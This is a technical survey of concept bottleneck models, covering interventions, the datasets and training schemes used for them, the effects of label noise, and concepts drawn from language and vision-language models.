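# Concept bottleneck models and training through human-named concepts

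## What a concept bottleneck model is

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a list of properties people have named, then computes its answer only from those predictions. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and introduced it with the example of a radiologist who uses a model to grade knee arthritis from x-rays. She might want to know whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. An ordinary image classifier maps pixels straight to a grade, so it has no number labelled "bone spur" that she could change to find out. With a concept bottleneck model, she can change that number and recompute the grade.

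The input x is the image, the concepts c are a list of values with one entry per named property, and y is the answer. The concept encoder g maps x to concept scores, and the label predictor f maps those scores to an answer, so the whole model is f(g(x)). The image can affect the answer only through the concept scores, which is why the model is called a "bottleneck" model. Training requires examples that include x, c and y, but the trained model needs only x because it predicts the concepts itself. Task accuracy measures how well f(g(x)) matches y, and concept accuracy measures how well g(x) matches c.

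Here is a toy example with invented numbers. For one x-ray, g produces three scores between 0 and 1: bone spur 0.9, narrowed joint space 0.3, and sclerosis (hardened bone beside the joint) 0.2. The linear label predictor multiplies these scores by weights of 3, 2 and 1, adds the results, subtracts 2.5, and outputs "severe" if the total is above zero.

3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 − 2.5 = 1.0

The answer is "severe", and the sum shows that this is mainly because of the bone spur, which supplies 2.7 of the 3.5 points. The radiologist then looks at the film, decides that the apparent spur is an imaging artefact, and changes its value from 0.9 to 0.

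3 × 0 + 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.2 − 2.5 = −1.7

The answer changes to "not severe". If she had set the joint-space score to 0 instead, the total would have been 0.4 and the answer would not have changed. Replacing a predicted concept value with another (usually the true one) and recomputing the answer is called an intervention.

Correcting a concept can be more practical than overruling the grade because users can sometimes judge the concepts but not the answer. Many people can tell that a bird's wing is red without being able to name the species. Even an expert may not know how much one corrected finding should change the answer, since the relationship between concepts and answer is often nonlinear (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*). *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes another use, which involves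 no mistake. The radiologist can enter "bone spur present" in advance as a hint, which she could hardly convey by editing pixels.

An intervention changes a concept's value inside the model but doesn't change the patient, so the concepts need only predict the answer, not cause it. Koh and colleagues illustrate this with swelling. If arthritis causes swelling and not the other way round, reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis. Giving the model the true value for swelling can still make its arthritis grade more accurate, because swelling is good evidence of arthritis.

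Unlike the toy model, a real model may use a small neural network as its label predictor, as the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues does, and then no simple list of weights explains the answer. In some newer designs, g produces a vector of numbers for each concept. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition covers these designs by adding a scoring function, which turns each vector into the single concept score that a user sees.

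### Looking for concepts in a finished network

An alternative that takes less work is to search for concepts inside a network that wasn't trained on them. The basic tool is a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict a label from the network's activations (the numbers its layers produce). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear probes on the activations for many images. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without affecting it. Their probes predicted the image classes, but the same method works for any label, including a concept.

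Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended this with concept activation vectors. An analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier runs photos of striped things and random photos through the network, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations at one layer. The vector perpendicular to the dividing boundary is the "striped" direction. The analyst then measures the share of zebra photos for which a small step in that direction raises the network's zebra score. The method doesn't require retraining the network, and some concepts took only about 30 images to define. Because any random set of photos also yields a direction, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photos, and discarded concepts whose results were inconsistent.

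Koh and colleagues had two objections to probing a trained network for concepts. First, the network may not have learned the concept in a form that a probe can read. When they trained linear probes on a standard bird classifier, the probes got about 9% of concept labels wrong, against about 3% for their bottleneck models. Second, even if a probe predicts "bone spur" perfectly, researchers still don't know how to alter the activations so that only the bone spur changes, which makes it hard to test whether the concept affects the network's answer.

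The second objection has weakened since. Laguna and colleagues showed how to intervene on a finished network using a small set of concept-labelled examples. They train a probe to read the concepts from one layer's activations. When a user supplies corrected concept values, an optimiser searches for new activations that stay close to the originals but from which the probe reads the corrected values. The remaining layers then compute an answer from the edited activations. Interventions therefore no longer require a bottleneck model. But a bottleneck model, at least on paper, computes its answer from the concept scores alone, while the answer from a finished network also depends on all the other information in the edited layer.

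Multi-task training resembles a concept bottleneck, but the network predicts the concepts and the answer on separate branches from the same internal features. It can display an accurate list of concepts next to its answer, but editing that list doesn't change the answer because no path leads from one to the other. A third arrangement feeds the label predictor both the concepts and the raw input. Editing a concept then affects the answer, but the input provides a side channel, a path for information that has no concept name. If the radiologist sets "bone spur" to 0, evidence of the spur can still reach the label predictor through the pixels.

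### From attributes to bottlenecks

The idea is older than the name. In 2009 several computer vision groups were building recognition systems on concepts, which they called "attributes". *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) describes a system that decides whether two photos show the same person. It runs 65 classifiers for traits such as eyeglasses and gray hair on both photos, and a final classifier compares the two lists of scores. The system cut the error rate on a standard test by about 24% relative to the best earlier method. The training labels came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Three workers had to agree on each label, and the group collected over 125,000 agreed labels in a month for less than $5,000.

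They also found that many cues to a person's identity have no concise description, a limit that has affected the field ever since. So they built a second set of classifiers that scored how much a facial feature, such as the mouth, resembled that of a particular reference person. Combining the two sets brought the error reduction to about 32%, which showed that the list of describable traits had left out useful information.

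Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used attributes to recognise animals for which the system had no training photos. A person describes the new animal using known attributes, and the system looks for images that fit the description. Their dataset covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes, with values from an existing table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, wanted systems that could report a "spotty dog" rather than just a dog, or describe an object they could not name.

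Deep networks trained end to end, from pixels to answer, then overtook these systems in accuracy. Attribute layers remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce. Around 2018, researchers began using them again inside deep networks built for particular jobs, such as diagnosing retinal disease. Koh and colleagues extended the idea to almost any network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty for wrong concepts. Their models did about as well as ordinary ones on x-rays and came fairly close on birds. Koh and colleagues were also the first to study systematically what happens when someone corrects the concepts. Their method still needed concept labels, but *CHOQOLATE* (2026) recounts how models that match images with text have since removed that requirement.

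### The two datasets behind most results

Koh and colleagues tested their models on knee X-rays and bird photographs, and much of the later evidence comes from the same two datasets, especially the bird one. The meaning of the results depends a good deal on how people made the concept labels.

The knees come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a long-running American study that enrolled 4,796 people aged 45 to 79, according to *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, an overview by NIAMS, the US government's arthritis institute. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 of them, where a data point is one knee at one visit. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the standard measure of how severe the arthritis looks on an x-ray. The 10 concepts describe bone spurs, sclerosis and joint-space narrowing at different places in the knee. All are ordinal, meaning that they come in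 ordered steps rather than as yes or no. The concept labels are instance-level, meaning that radiologists assessed individual knees, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept labels. Since radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade, the concepts should nearly determine it.

Radiologists graded joint-space narrowing for everyone, but they assessed the other concepts only in people who had reached at least grade 2 in one knee at some point. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and set the missing labels to zero, so some concept labels come from the grade rather than from a radiologist's reading of the X-ray. The zeros also made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees by their concepts, so they merged those two grades and predicted four levels instead of five.

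*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011), known as CUB, is the source of the birds. It contains 11,788 photographs from Flickr, covering 200 species. Wah and colleagues took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. Most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one body part, and 15 are for belly colour alone. Mechanical Turk workers labelled the attributes for every photo. A single worker, usually not a birder, made each judgement, and workers could disagree about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown.

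To clean this up, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photos have the label "black wings", every crow photo gets that label. They then dropped every attribute present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, which reduced the number of attributes from 312 to 112. The resulting labels are class-level, so every photo of a species has the same list, regardless of the bird's sex or whether its wings are visible. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these labels agree with the original photo-by-photo ones only about 82% of the time.

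### How much a list of concepts can carry

Whether 112 concepts are enough to identify a bird depends on how much information they carry about its species, which is usually measured by mutual information. The mutual information of A and B, written I(A;B), is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, in bits. If half of all knees are graded severe, learning whether a knee is severe removes one bit of uncertainty. A yes-or-no concept that always matches the grade supplies the full bit, one that matches it 90% of the time (and errs equally in both directions) supplies about 0.53 bits, and a coin flip supplies none. Telling apart 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits, so it requires at least eight yes-or-no concepts.

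In a concept bottleneck model, the answer depends on the image only through the concept scores, so later processing can't recover information about the image that the scores lack. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem Alain and Bengio invoke. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z has no more information about X than Y does.

This is why an incomplete concept set, one that lacks information needed to predict the answer, is a problem. A set is incomplete if seeing the image would still help predict the answer once the true value of every concept is known. For a complete set, I(Y;X|C), the information that the image X adds about the answer Y when the concepts C are already known, is close to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is a list without "scales" for a model that has to recognise reptiles. A lizard and a newt both have four legs and a long tail, so a list with only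 those two concepts describes them identically, even though a photo would show the difference. Adding "scales" to the list distinguishes them.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are the normal case, since labels cost money and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. That seems right for most tasks other than those experts define by a checklist, such as arthritis grading. A model with an incomplete set can use only the information its concepts express and confuse lizards with newts. Or it can tell them apart because other information about the animal gets into the exact values of the concept scores, which is called leakage. The "four legs" score then no longer represents only whether the animal has four legs.

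Saralajew and colleagues describe the appeal of these models as the promise that people can inspect a decision through the concepts that produced it and correct the decision by correcting those concepts. For the radiologist, inspection means that a score of 0.9 next to "bone spur" reflects a spur on the film and helped determine the grade. Correction means that when she changes the score to 0, the grade changes to what it should be for a knee without a spur. Good task accuracy and good concept accuracy don't establish that either promise holds, because a model could have both while predicting the spur from some other feature that tends to accompany spurs.

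## Training a bottleneck on concepts that people have annotated

Koh and colleagues resize a layer to k units, one per concept. The layers up to and including this one form g, and the later layers form f. Each unit has its own loss, a penalty that grows as the unit's output moves further from the concept's label.

For a yes-or-no concept, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the labelled value. If the model gives "bone spur" a probability of 0.9 and the label is "present", the loss is 0.11. If the label is "absent", p is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. The x-ray concepts come in ordered steps, so Koh and colleagues use the squared difference between prediction and label for them. Most birds lack most of the attributes, so a unit in the bird model could get a low loss by nearly always predicting "absent". To prevent this, they give extra weight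 to "present" labels.

### Three training schemes

The remaining choice is whether to train f and g separately, one after the other, or together. In the formulas below, Lconcept is the sum of the k concept losses for one example, Ltask is the loss for that example's answer, and Σ sums over the training examples.

Independent training fits both parts to the annotators' labels:

g minimises Σ Lconcept(g(x), c)

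f minimises Σ Ltask(f(c), y)

During training, f receives only labelled concept values, but when the model is in use, it receives the predictions g(x), which contain errors.

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the scores that g produces:

f minimises Σ Ltask(f(g(x)), y)

If g is bad at detecting sclerosis, f can learn to give the sclerosis score less weight.

Joint training fits both parts at once:

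f and g minimise Σ [Ltask(f(g(x)), y) + λ Lconcept(g(x), c)]

Now errors in the answer change g as well as f, and the weight λ sets how much the concept labels count. Suppose an adjustment to g would lower the task loss by 0.05 and raise the concept loss by 0.02. The total loss would fall by 0.03 with λ = 1, so training would push g toward the adjustment, but it would rise by 0.15 with λ = 10, so training would push g away from it. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect, and the result is an ordinary network with a layer of k units. As λ approaches infinity, the concept labels alone determine g, and f adapts to the scores g produces, which amounts to sequential training.

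Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one with the best task accuracy among those that preserved high concept accuracy. This was 1 for the x-rays and 0.01 for the birds. The formula adds up the losses of 10 concepts for the x-rays and 112 for the birds, so the weights on the average loss per concept are closer together, at 10 and 1.12. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025) divides the concept loss by the number of concepts, so values of λ may not be comparable between papers.

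Extreme values of λ cause problems in practice. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) reports that for one newer design, task accuracy fell when λ was high and concept accuracy fell when it was low, while values between 1 and 2.5 worked well for both. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), models with λ of 10 or more exceeded 90% task accuracy on a synthetic dataset in only three of five training runs. A very large λ is therefore a poor substitute for sequential training, which trains f in a separate run.

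### What g passes to f

For a yes-or-no concept, g first computes a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability, and rounding turns the probability into a hard 0 or 1. If two images have logits of 2 and 5, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.99, and both round to 1. So f receives very different values for the two images if it takes logits, similar values if it takes probabilities, and the same value if it takes hard 0s and 1s.

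Koh and colleagues trained the independent f on hard labels but fed logits to the sequential and joint versions of f. When they fed probabilities to f in a joint bird model instead, the model's error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They suspect that the sigmoid makes training harder. Logits may also lower the error by carrying more information about the species that the concepts don't express, since *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* found that logit models leak more than probability models even at the best λ. However, logits are awkward to correct by hand because no particular logit means "certainly present".

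### The x-ray and bird experiments

For the x-rays, g is a ResNet-18, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet photos. Koh and colleagues retrained its last 12 convolutional layers, added a layer with 10 concept outputs, and used a small three-layer network as f. The Osteoarthritis Initiative has 18 findings besides the grade, but they dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. The network couldn't learn these rare findings, and including them made the grades less accurate. For the birds, g is Inception-v3, a larger network also trained on ImageNet, and f is a single linear layer, so the score for each species is a weighted sum of the 112 concept values.

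The standard models have the same layers but train without concept labels, and their concept errors come from linear probes. The multi-task models predict the concepts on a separate branch. For birds, the table gives the share of wrong answers. For x-rays, it gives the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Grades run from 0 to 3, so an RMSE of 0.42 is a bit under half a grade.

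| Model | X-ray grade (RMSE) | Bird species (error) | X-ray concepts (RMSE) | Bird concepts (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.034 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 | 0.527 | 0.034 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 | 0.543 | 0.031 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 0.175 | 0.680 | 0.093 |
| Multi-task | 0.425 | 0.162 | – | – |

On x-rays, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard one. On birds, the independent and sequential models made about 24% errors, against 17.5% for the standard model, and joint training closed most of that gap. Standard models without the narrow layer did about as well as those with it (an error of 0.443 on x-rays and 17.3% on birds), so the gap comes from training the layer to match the concepts and giving f no other input, not from the layer's width. The multi-task model had the same concept labels as the joint model and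 made 16.2% errors, so the labels are useful for recognising birds.

The bottleneck models also outperform the probes on x-rays. Koh and colleagues had rescaled the x-ray concepts to have a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an RMSE of about 1. On birds, always answering "absent" already gives a fairly low error, so the F1 score is a better measure. It combines the share of "present" predictions that are right with the share of present attributes found. The bottleneck models scored 0.92 and the probes scored 0.77.

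Koh and colleagues concluded that the models achieved high concept accuracy without losing task accuracy in these two tasks. For birds, that conclusion depends on the class-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a network that recognises the species could use a lookup table to get all 112 concepts right without detecting any of them in the photo. Since the class-level labels match the labels for individual photos only about 82% of the time, reaching 97% concept accuracy requires predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible. This may also be why the joint model, which was the best of the three at naming species, had the lowest concept error on birds.

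Saralajew and colleagues also trained a joint model on each kind of label. It reached 94.8% concept accuracy and 72.6% task accuracy with class-level labels, compared with 80.2% and 58.2% with the original photo-by-photo labels. The majority vote removes many labelling mistakes, but it also trains the model to predict a leg colour when the legs are hidden.

### When concepts save training data

On x-rays, the sequential model needed only about 25% of the data to match a standard model trained on all of it. There was no such saving on birds, where the standard and joint models were more accurate than the other two at every dataset size, and the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one when data were scarce.

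Koh and colleagues analysed a simple linear case to see when a bottleneck should help. The input consists of d random numbers, each of the k concepts is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. The standard model fits one regression from input to answer. An independent bottleneck model fits one from input to concepts and another from concepts to answer. A model's excess error is the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows, the two models' excess errors satisfy

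bottleneck / standard ≤ ((k/d) σy² + σc²) / (σy² + σc²)

where σy² is the variance of the noise in the answer and σc² is the variance of the noise in each concept.

With k = 10 concepts, d = 1,000 inputs, σy² = 1 and σc² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck model has at most a tenth of the standard model's excess error.

The excess error of a regression is roughly the number of coefficients times the noise variance, divided by the number of examples. With 100,000 examples, the standard model estimates 1,000 coefficients with both kinds of noise, so its excess error is 1,000 × 1.1 / 100,000 = 0.011. The bottleneck model also learns from 1,000 inputs, but with only the smaller concept noise, which contributes 1,000 × 0.1 / 100,000 = 0.001. The larger noise in the answer affects only the 10 coefficients of the second regression and adds 10 × 1 / 100,000 = 0.0001, for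 a total of 0.0011. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, the bound rises to about 0.5 and most of the benefit disappears.

The bound can't exceed 1, so in this setting the bottleneck never does worse. But the setting assumes that the concepts cover everything the answer depends on. If they omitted something, the bottleneck model would make an error that more data couldn't remove. The bound also doesn't cover labelling mistakes. Its concept noise is real variation that can't be predicted from the input, and the answer depends on the resulting concept values. The x-ray task resembles this favourable case, because ten concepts nearly determine the grade and the input has 512 by 512 pixels.

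### Changing the background

A standard classifier can learn to recognise gulls partly by the sea behind them. Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test whether a bottleneck reduces such shortcuts. They cut each bird out of its photo and pasted it onto a new scene, using one randomly chosen type of place for each species. They then shuffled the pairings of species and places for the test images, so the black-billed cuckoo, for example, appears on forest paths in training and in coffee shops at test time.

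The standard model got 62.7% of the test birds wrong. The joint and independent models got 48.2% wrong, and the sequential model got 49.6% wrong. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share a concept such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds in the training images and no single background predicts it well. The bottleneck models still got about half the birds wrong, so they had only partly avoided the shortcut. Koh and colleagues also don't expect just any list of concepts to protect a model, since some concepts might be tied to the background as closely as the answer is.

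Later tests support that caution. When Huang and colleagues masked the backgrounds of ordinary CUB photos, the task accuracy of a plain bottleneck model fell from 65.3% to 36.0%, while its concept accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 85.3%. Part of the drop may have occurred because masked photos look unusual rather than because background clues were missing. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared bottleneck and standard models under several kinds of disturbance and found that the structure of the task mainly determined which was more robust.

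### What the labels cost

The x-ray model needs fewer images than the standard model but more labels. It uses a quarter of the training set, about 5,300 knees, each labeled with ten concepts and a grade, for a total of roughly 59,000 labels. The standard model used about 21,000 grades. Koh and colleagues argue that the exchange can still be worthwhile in medicine, where a new example may require an invasive procedure on a patient, while a doctor already reading an x-ray can record a few more findings with fairly little extra effort.

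Labels from the general public cost less, but the total can still be large when there are many concepts. In 2009, Kumar and colleagues paid up to four cents per face label. At four cents per label, labelling 112 concepts in 10,000 photos would cost about $45,000.

Labelling only some of the data saves money but can greatly reduce a plain bottleneck model's task accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained on CUB with 20% and then 10% of the concept labels. Task accuracy fell from 65.3% to 24.1% and then 10.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 89.6% and then 85.5%. With 10% of the labels, a design that represents each concept by a vector of numbers kept 59.4% task accuracy, and Huang and colleagues' own variant, which adds a penalty that groups the network's internal features, kept 63.5%. Each figure comes from one training run. The last two results also don't show that the models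 predicted species from the concepts themselves, because with so few labels they may have used other information in their concept representations.

A cheaper approach is to choose carefully which labels to buy. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) starts from machine-labelled concepts, has people annotate 40 examples, and then asks them about the concepts for which a statistical model's uncertainty is highest. Choosing concepts at random also gave competitive results, so most of the benefit may come from having some human labels. Annotators can also record how sure they are, as CUB's workers did. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) uses their ratings to weight the concept loss, giving guesses zero weight and labels marked "probably" a third of the weight of fully certain ones.

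### What wrong labels do

Koh and colleagues removed as much noise from the bird labels as they could. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, did the opposite and flipped each concept label with a fixed probability before training. These are their results on CUB with independent training:

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
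| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% |

A concept accuracy of 85.4% means that the model gets about 16 of the 112 concepts wrong for each bird, more than enough to confuse one sparrow species with another. Huang and colleagues' model with a tenth of the labels had almost the same concept accuracy and was also close to useless at naming species. An average concept accuracy between 80% and 90% is therefore a poor guide to whether a plain bottleneck can do a fine-grained task.

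The errors are also concentrated in the concepts that most influence the model's answer. Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the concepts accounted for most of the damage. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on these concepts was 66%, compared with 99% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all in this group.

Park and colleagues suggest that the vulnerable concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise makes rare but informative concepts harder to learn. For example, if 5% of photos show a crest and a fifth of all labels are flipped, 4% of the photos are crested birds labelled "crest" and 19% are crestless birds labelled "crest". Only about one "crest" label in six is correct.

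The noise damages f as well as g. When Park and colleagues gave f the true value of every concept, it classified 99.8% of birds correctly after training on clean labels, but only 53.1% after training with 40% of labels flipped.

Errors in the answer labels do much less harm than errors in the concept labels. Park and colleagues found that adding answer errors to data that already had concept errors made almost no difference, which they attribute to the linear f having too little capacity to memorise the mistakes. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports similar robustness to these errors on synthetic images of number puzzles. With 30% of the answer labels flipped, an ordinary network lost about 20 points of accuracy and a bottleneck model lost about five.

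Random flips are a simplification, because people tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly. Park and colleagues also tried mistakes confined to groups of related concepts, such as wing colours, and got broadly similar results. Noise did less harm on the animal dataset AwA2, where task accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 82.3% at 20% noise. Its 50 classes differ more from one another than 200 bird species do, so a few wrong concepts are less likely to change the answer.

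Even correct labels can become wrong during training. Programmers routinely crop training images at random to add variety, and a crop may cut off the tail of an animal still labeled "striped tail". Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* and propose a different concept loss. For each concept, the program samples a value from the model's predicted probability and updates the model only if that value differs from the label, whereas cross-entropy produces some update on nearly every example.

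Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels disturb the updates less under their loss than under cross-entropy. The proof is weaker support than it seems, because the updates from correct labels shrink too, and halving the cross-entropy would satisfy the same inequality. The experiments are more persuasive. On CUB with no added noise, the new loss raised a joint model's task accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. When they flipped more of the labels that CUB's workers had been unsure about, it raised accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%.

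Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours network weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It added about four points of task accuracy at 20% noise and one point at 40%. Since it also added nearly five points with clean labels, it seems to be more a general improvement than a remedy for noise.

### Choosing a scheme

Independent training suits a model whose concepts people will correct, because f has learned from the same kind of values they will enter. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray experiment, the independent model was the most accurate of the three once all the concepts were set to their true values. Independent training also lets experts write f themselves when they know the rule. On the number puzzles in *Measuring What Matters*, a model with the known rule as f lost no accuracy when answer labels were wrong, because f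 did not have to learn from them.

The drawback is that f never learns to handle g's mistakes. How much this matters varies. On images of manufacturing defects, *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that independent and joint training performed similarly, and used joint training because it detected faulty items slightly better. The design of f can also reduce the effect of g's mistakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) found that f was less affected by wrong concepts when it picked the class whose typical concept list was closest to the predicted list than when it used a weighted sum.

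Sequential training lets f adapt to g's mistakes, while only the concept labels shape g. On x-rays, it matched the accuracy of joint training, so there was little reason to let the task loss alter the concepts. On birds, its error rate was over four percentage points higher than that of joint training.

Joint training is attractive when the concepts aren't enough for the task, but the extra accuracy can come from information that the concept names don't describe. Saralajew and colleagues added the task loss to a network that computed each concept score from a small patch of the image. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting the species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

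The same problem appears when concept labels are noisy. Park and colleagues found that joint training preserved task accuracy better than the other schemes. With 40% of the concept labels flipped, the joint model's task accuracy on AwA2 fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%. But on CUB at the same noise level, its concept accuracy was 57.3%, not far above a coin flip, compared with 85.4% for the other two schemes. A developer who looked only at task accuracy would pick the joint model and get concept scores that are nearly useless for describing the bird.

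Ramachandram's model combines the approaches by training on the concepts alone for 10 passes through the data, then on the concepts and the task together for another 90. In those 90 passes, the parts that produce the concepts learn ten times more slowly than the classifier. When Ramachandram removed this slowdown, the component that separates the bird from its background stopped working, because the classifier had learned shortcuts that didn't need it.

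## Taking concepts from language and vision-language models

Most image collections have no concept labels, and paying people to label 112 concepts in every photo is rarely realistic. Since about 2022, researchers have taken concepts from existing models instead. Typically, a language model such as GPT-3 lists the properties of each class, and a vision-language model scores how well each property fits an image.

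The vision-language model is usually CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for text, with vectors of the same length. Training pushed the vectors of matching images and captions to point in similar directions. To score a photo of a bird for "red head", a program computes both vectors and takes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score measures how well the words suit the photo as a caption, which isn't quite the same as whether the bird's head is red.

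### Converting a finished network

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a trained network and leave it unchanged. They need one vector per concept in the space of the network's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. For "stripes", they can compute a concept activation vector, as Kim and colleagues did, from images with and without stripes. Fifty pairs of images per concept were enough, and they could come from a different dataset. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, they need no concept images, because CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for the word "stripes" in the same space.

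The score for concept i is the projection of the features h onto the concept vector v:

score_i = (h · v_i) / ‖v_i‖²

For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (2, 0), the score is 6/4 = 1.5, and the second feature has no effect. The frozen network and the concept vectors together form g. The label predictor f is a linear layer trained on the ordinary answer labels, with a penalty on its weights w called the elastic net:

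α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw²

The first term pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the second keeps the others small. This makes the layer sparse, so each answer depends on a limited number of concepts.

For everyday objects, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took concept names from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers". This gave them 206 concepts for the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset. CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma, so they learned these concepts from labelled skin images. With only eight such concepts, the converted model detected malignant lesions almost as well as the original network.

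When the concepts aren't sufficient, Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer an optional residual. They freeze f, train a second linear model r to predict the answer directly from the features, and add the two outputs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, this raised task accuracy from 52% to 68%, close to the original network's 70%. But r bypasses the concepts, so the 16-point gain came from information with no concept name.

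Concept vectors learned from another dataset's images can also misidentify concepts in the task images. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, using concept images that looked very different from the task images. The vectors identified concepts with 98% accuracy on the borrowed images but only 77% on the task images. The trained f still had 100% task accuracy, but accuracy fell to 21% when they replaced f with a label predictor that applied the correct rule from true concepts to classes. The trained f had learned to predict classes from scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

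They also propose a warning test that needs no concept labels for the task images. A developer trains a classifier on the network's features to tell the borrowed images from the task images. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less the developer should trust the borrowed concepts. On Elements, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss of concept accuracy.

### Label-free models, followed through one species

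The text-only version of the post-hoc method works only if the network is CLIP's own image encoder. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction by using CLIP's scores as training targets for any network.

For each of the 200 species, a program sends GPT-3 the prompt "List the most important features for recognizing something as a" followed by the species' name, along with two examples of good answers. It runs each prompt twice and pools the answers. For most other datasets, the program also asks for things commonly seen around each class and for broader categories the class belongs to.

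The pooled list contains a lot of poor concepts, so Oikarinen and colleagues apply five filters:

- They delete concepts longer than 30 characters.
- They delete concepts whose text vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with any class name, since "it is a cat because it is a cat" explains nothing.
- They delete near-duplicates, meaning concepts with a similarity above 0.9 to one already on the list.
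- They delete concepts that get low CLIP scores even on the five training images that fit them best.
- After training the concept layer, they delete concepts that it failed to learn.

After filtering, 211 concepts remained for CUB, including "a red head". On ImageNet, the filters cut the list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380 in one test. Turning off a single filter usually changed task accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so a developer couldn't tell from task accuracy alone whether the list was clean.

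Next, CLIP scores every training photo for every concept. Let P_i be the list of CLIP scores for concept i, with one entry per photo. The bird network, which stays frozen, turns each photo into features, and a matrix W turns the features into concept scores. Let q_i be the resulting list of scores for concept i. Training adjusts W so that the two lists rise and fall together. The program rescales each list to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 (shown by a bar), cubes every entry and takes the cosine similarity:

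sim_i = (q̄_i³ · P̄_i³) / (‖q̄_i³‖ ‖P̄_i³‖)

L(W) = −Σ sim_i

Cubing gives the most weight to photos with extreme scores. A photo two standard deviations above the mean enters the formula as 8, while a photo half a standard deviation above it enters as 0.125. So for "a red head", W mainly has to match CLIP on photos with unusually high or low CLIP scores for that phrase. The fifth filter then removes any concept whose similarity on held-out photos is below 0.45.

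Because of the rescaling, the loss depends only on how photos compare with one another. A rescaled score of 0 means that the photo's score for "a red head" is average, and there is no score that means the head isn't red.

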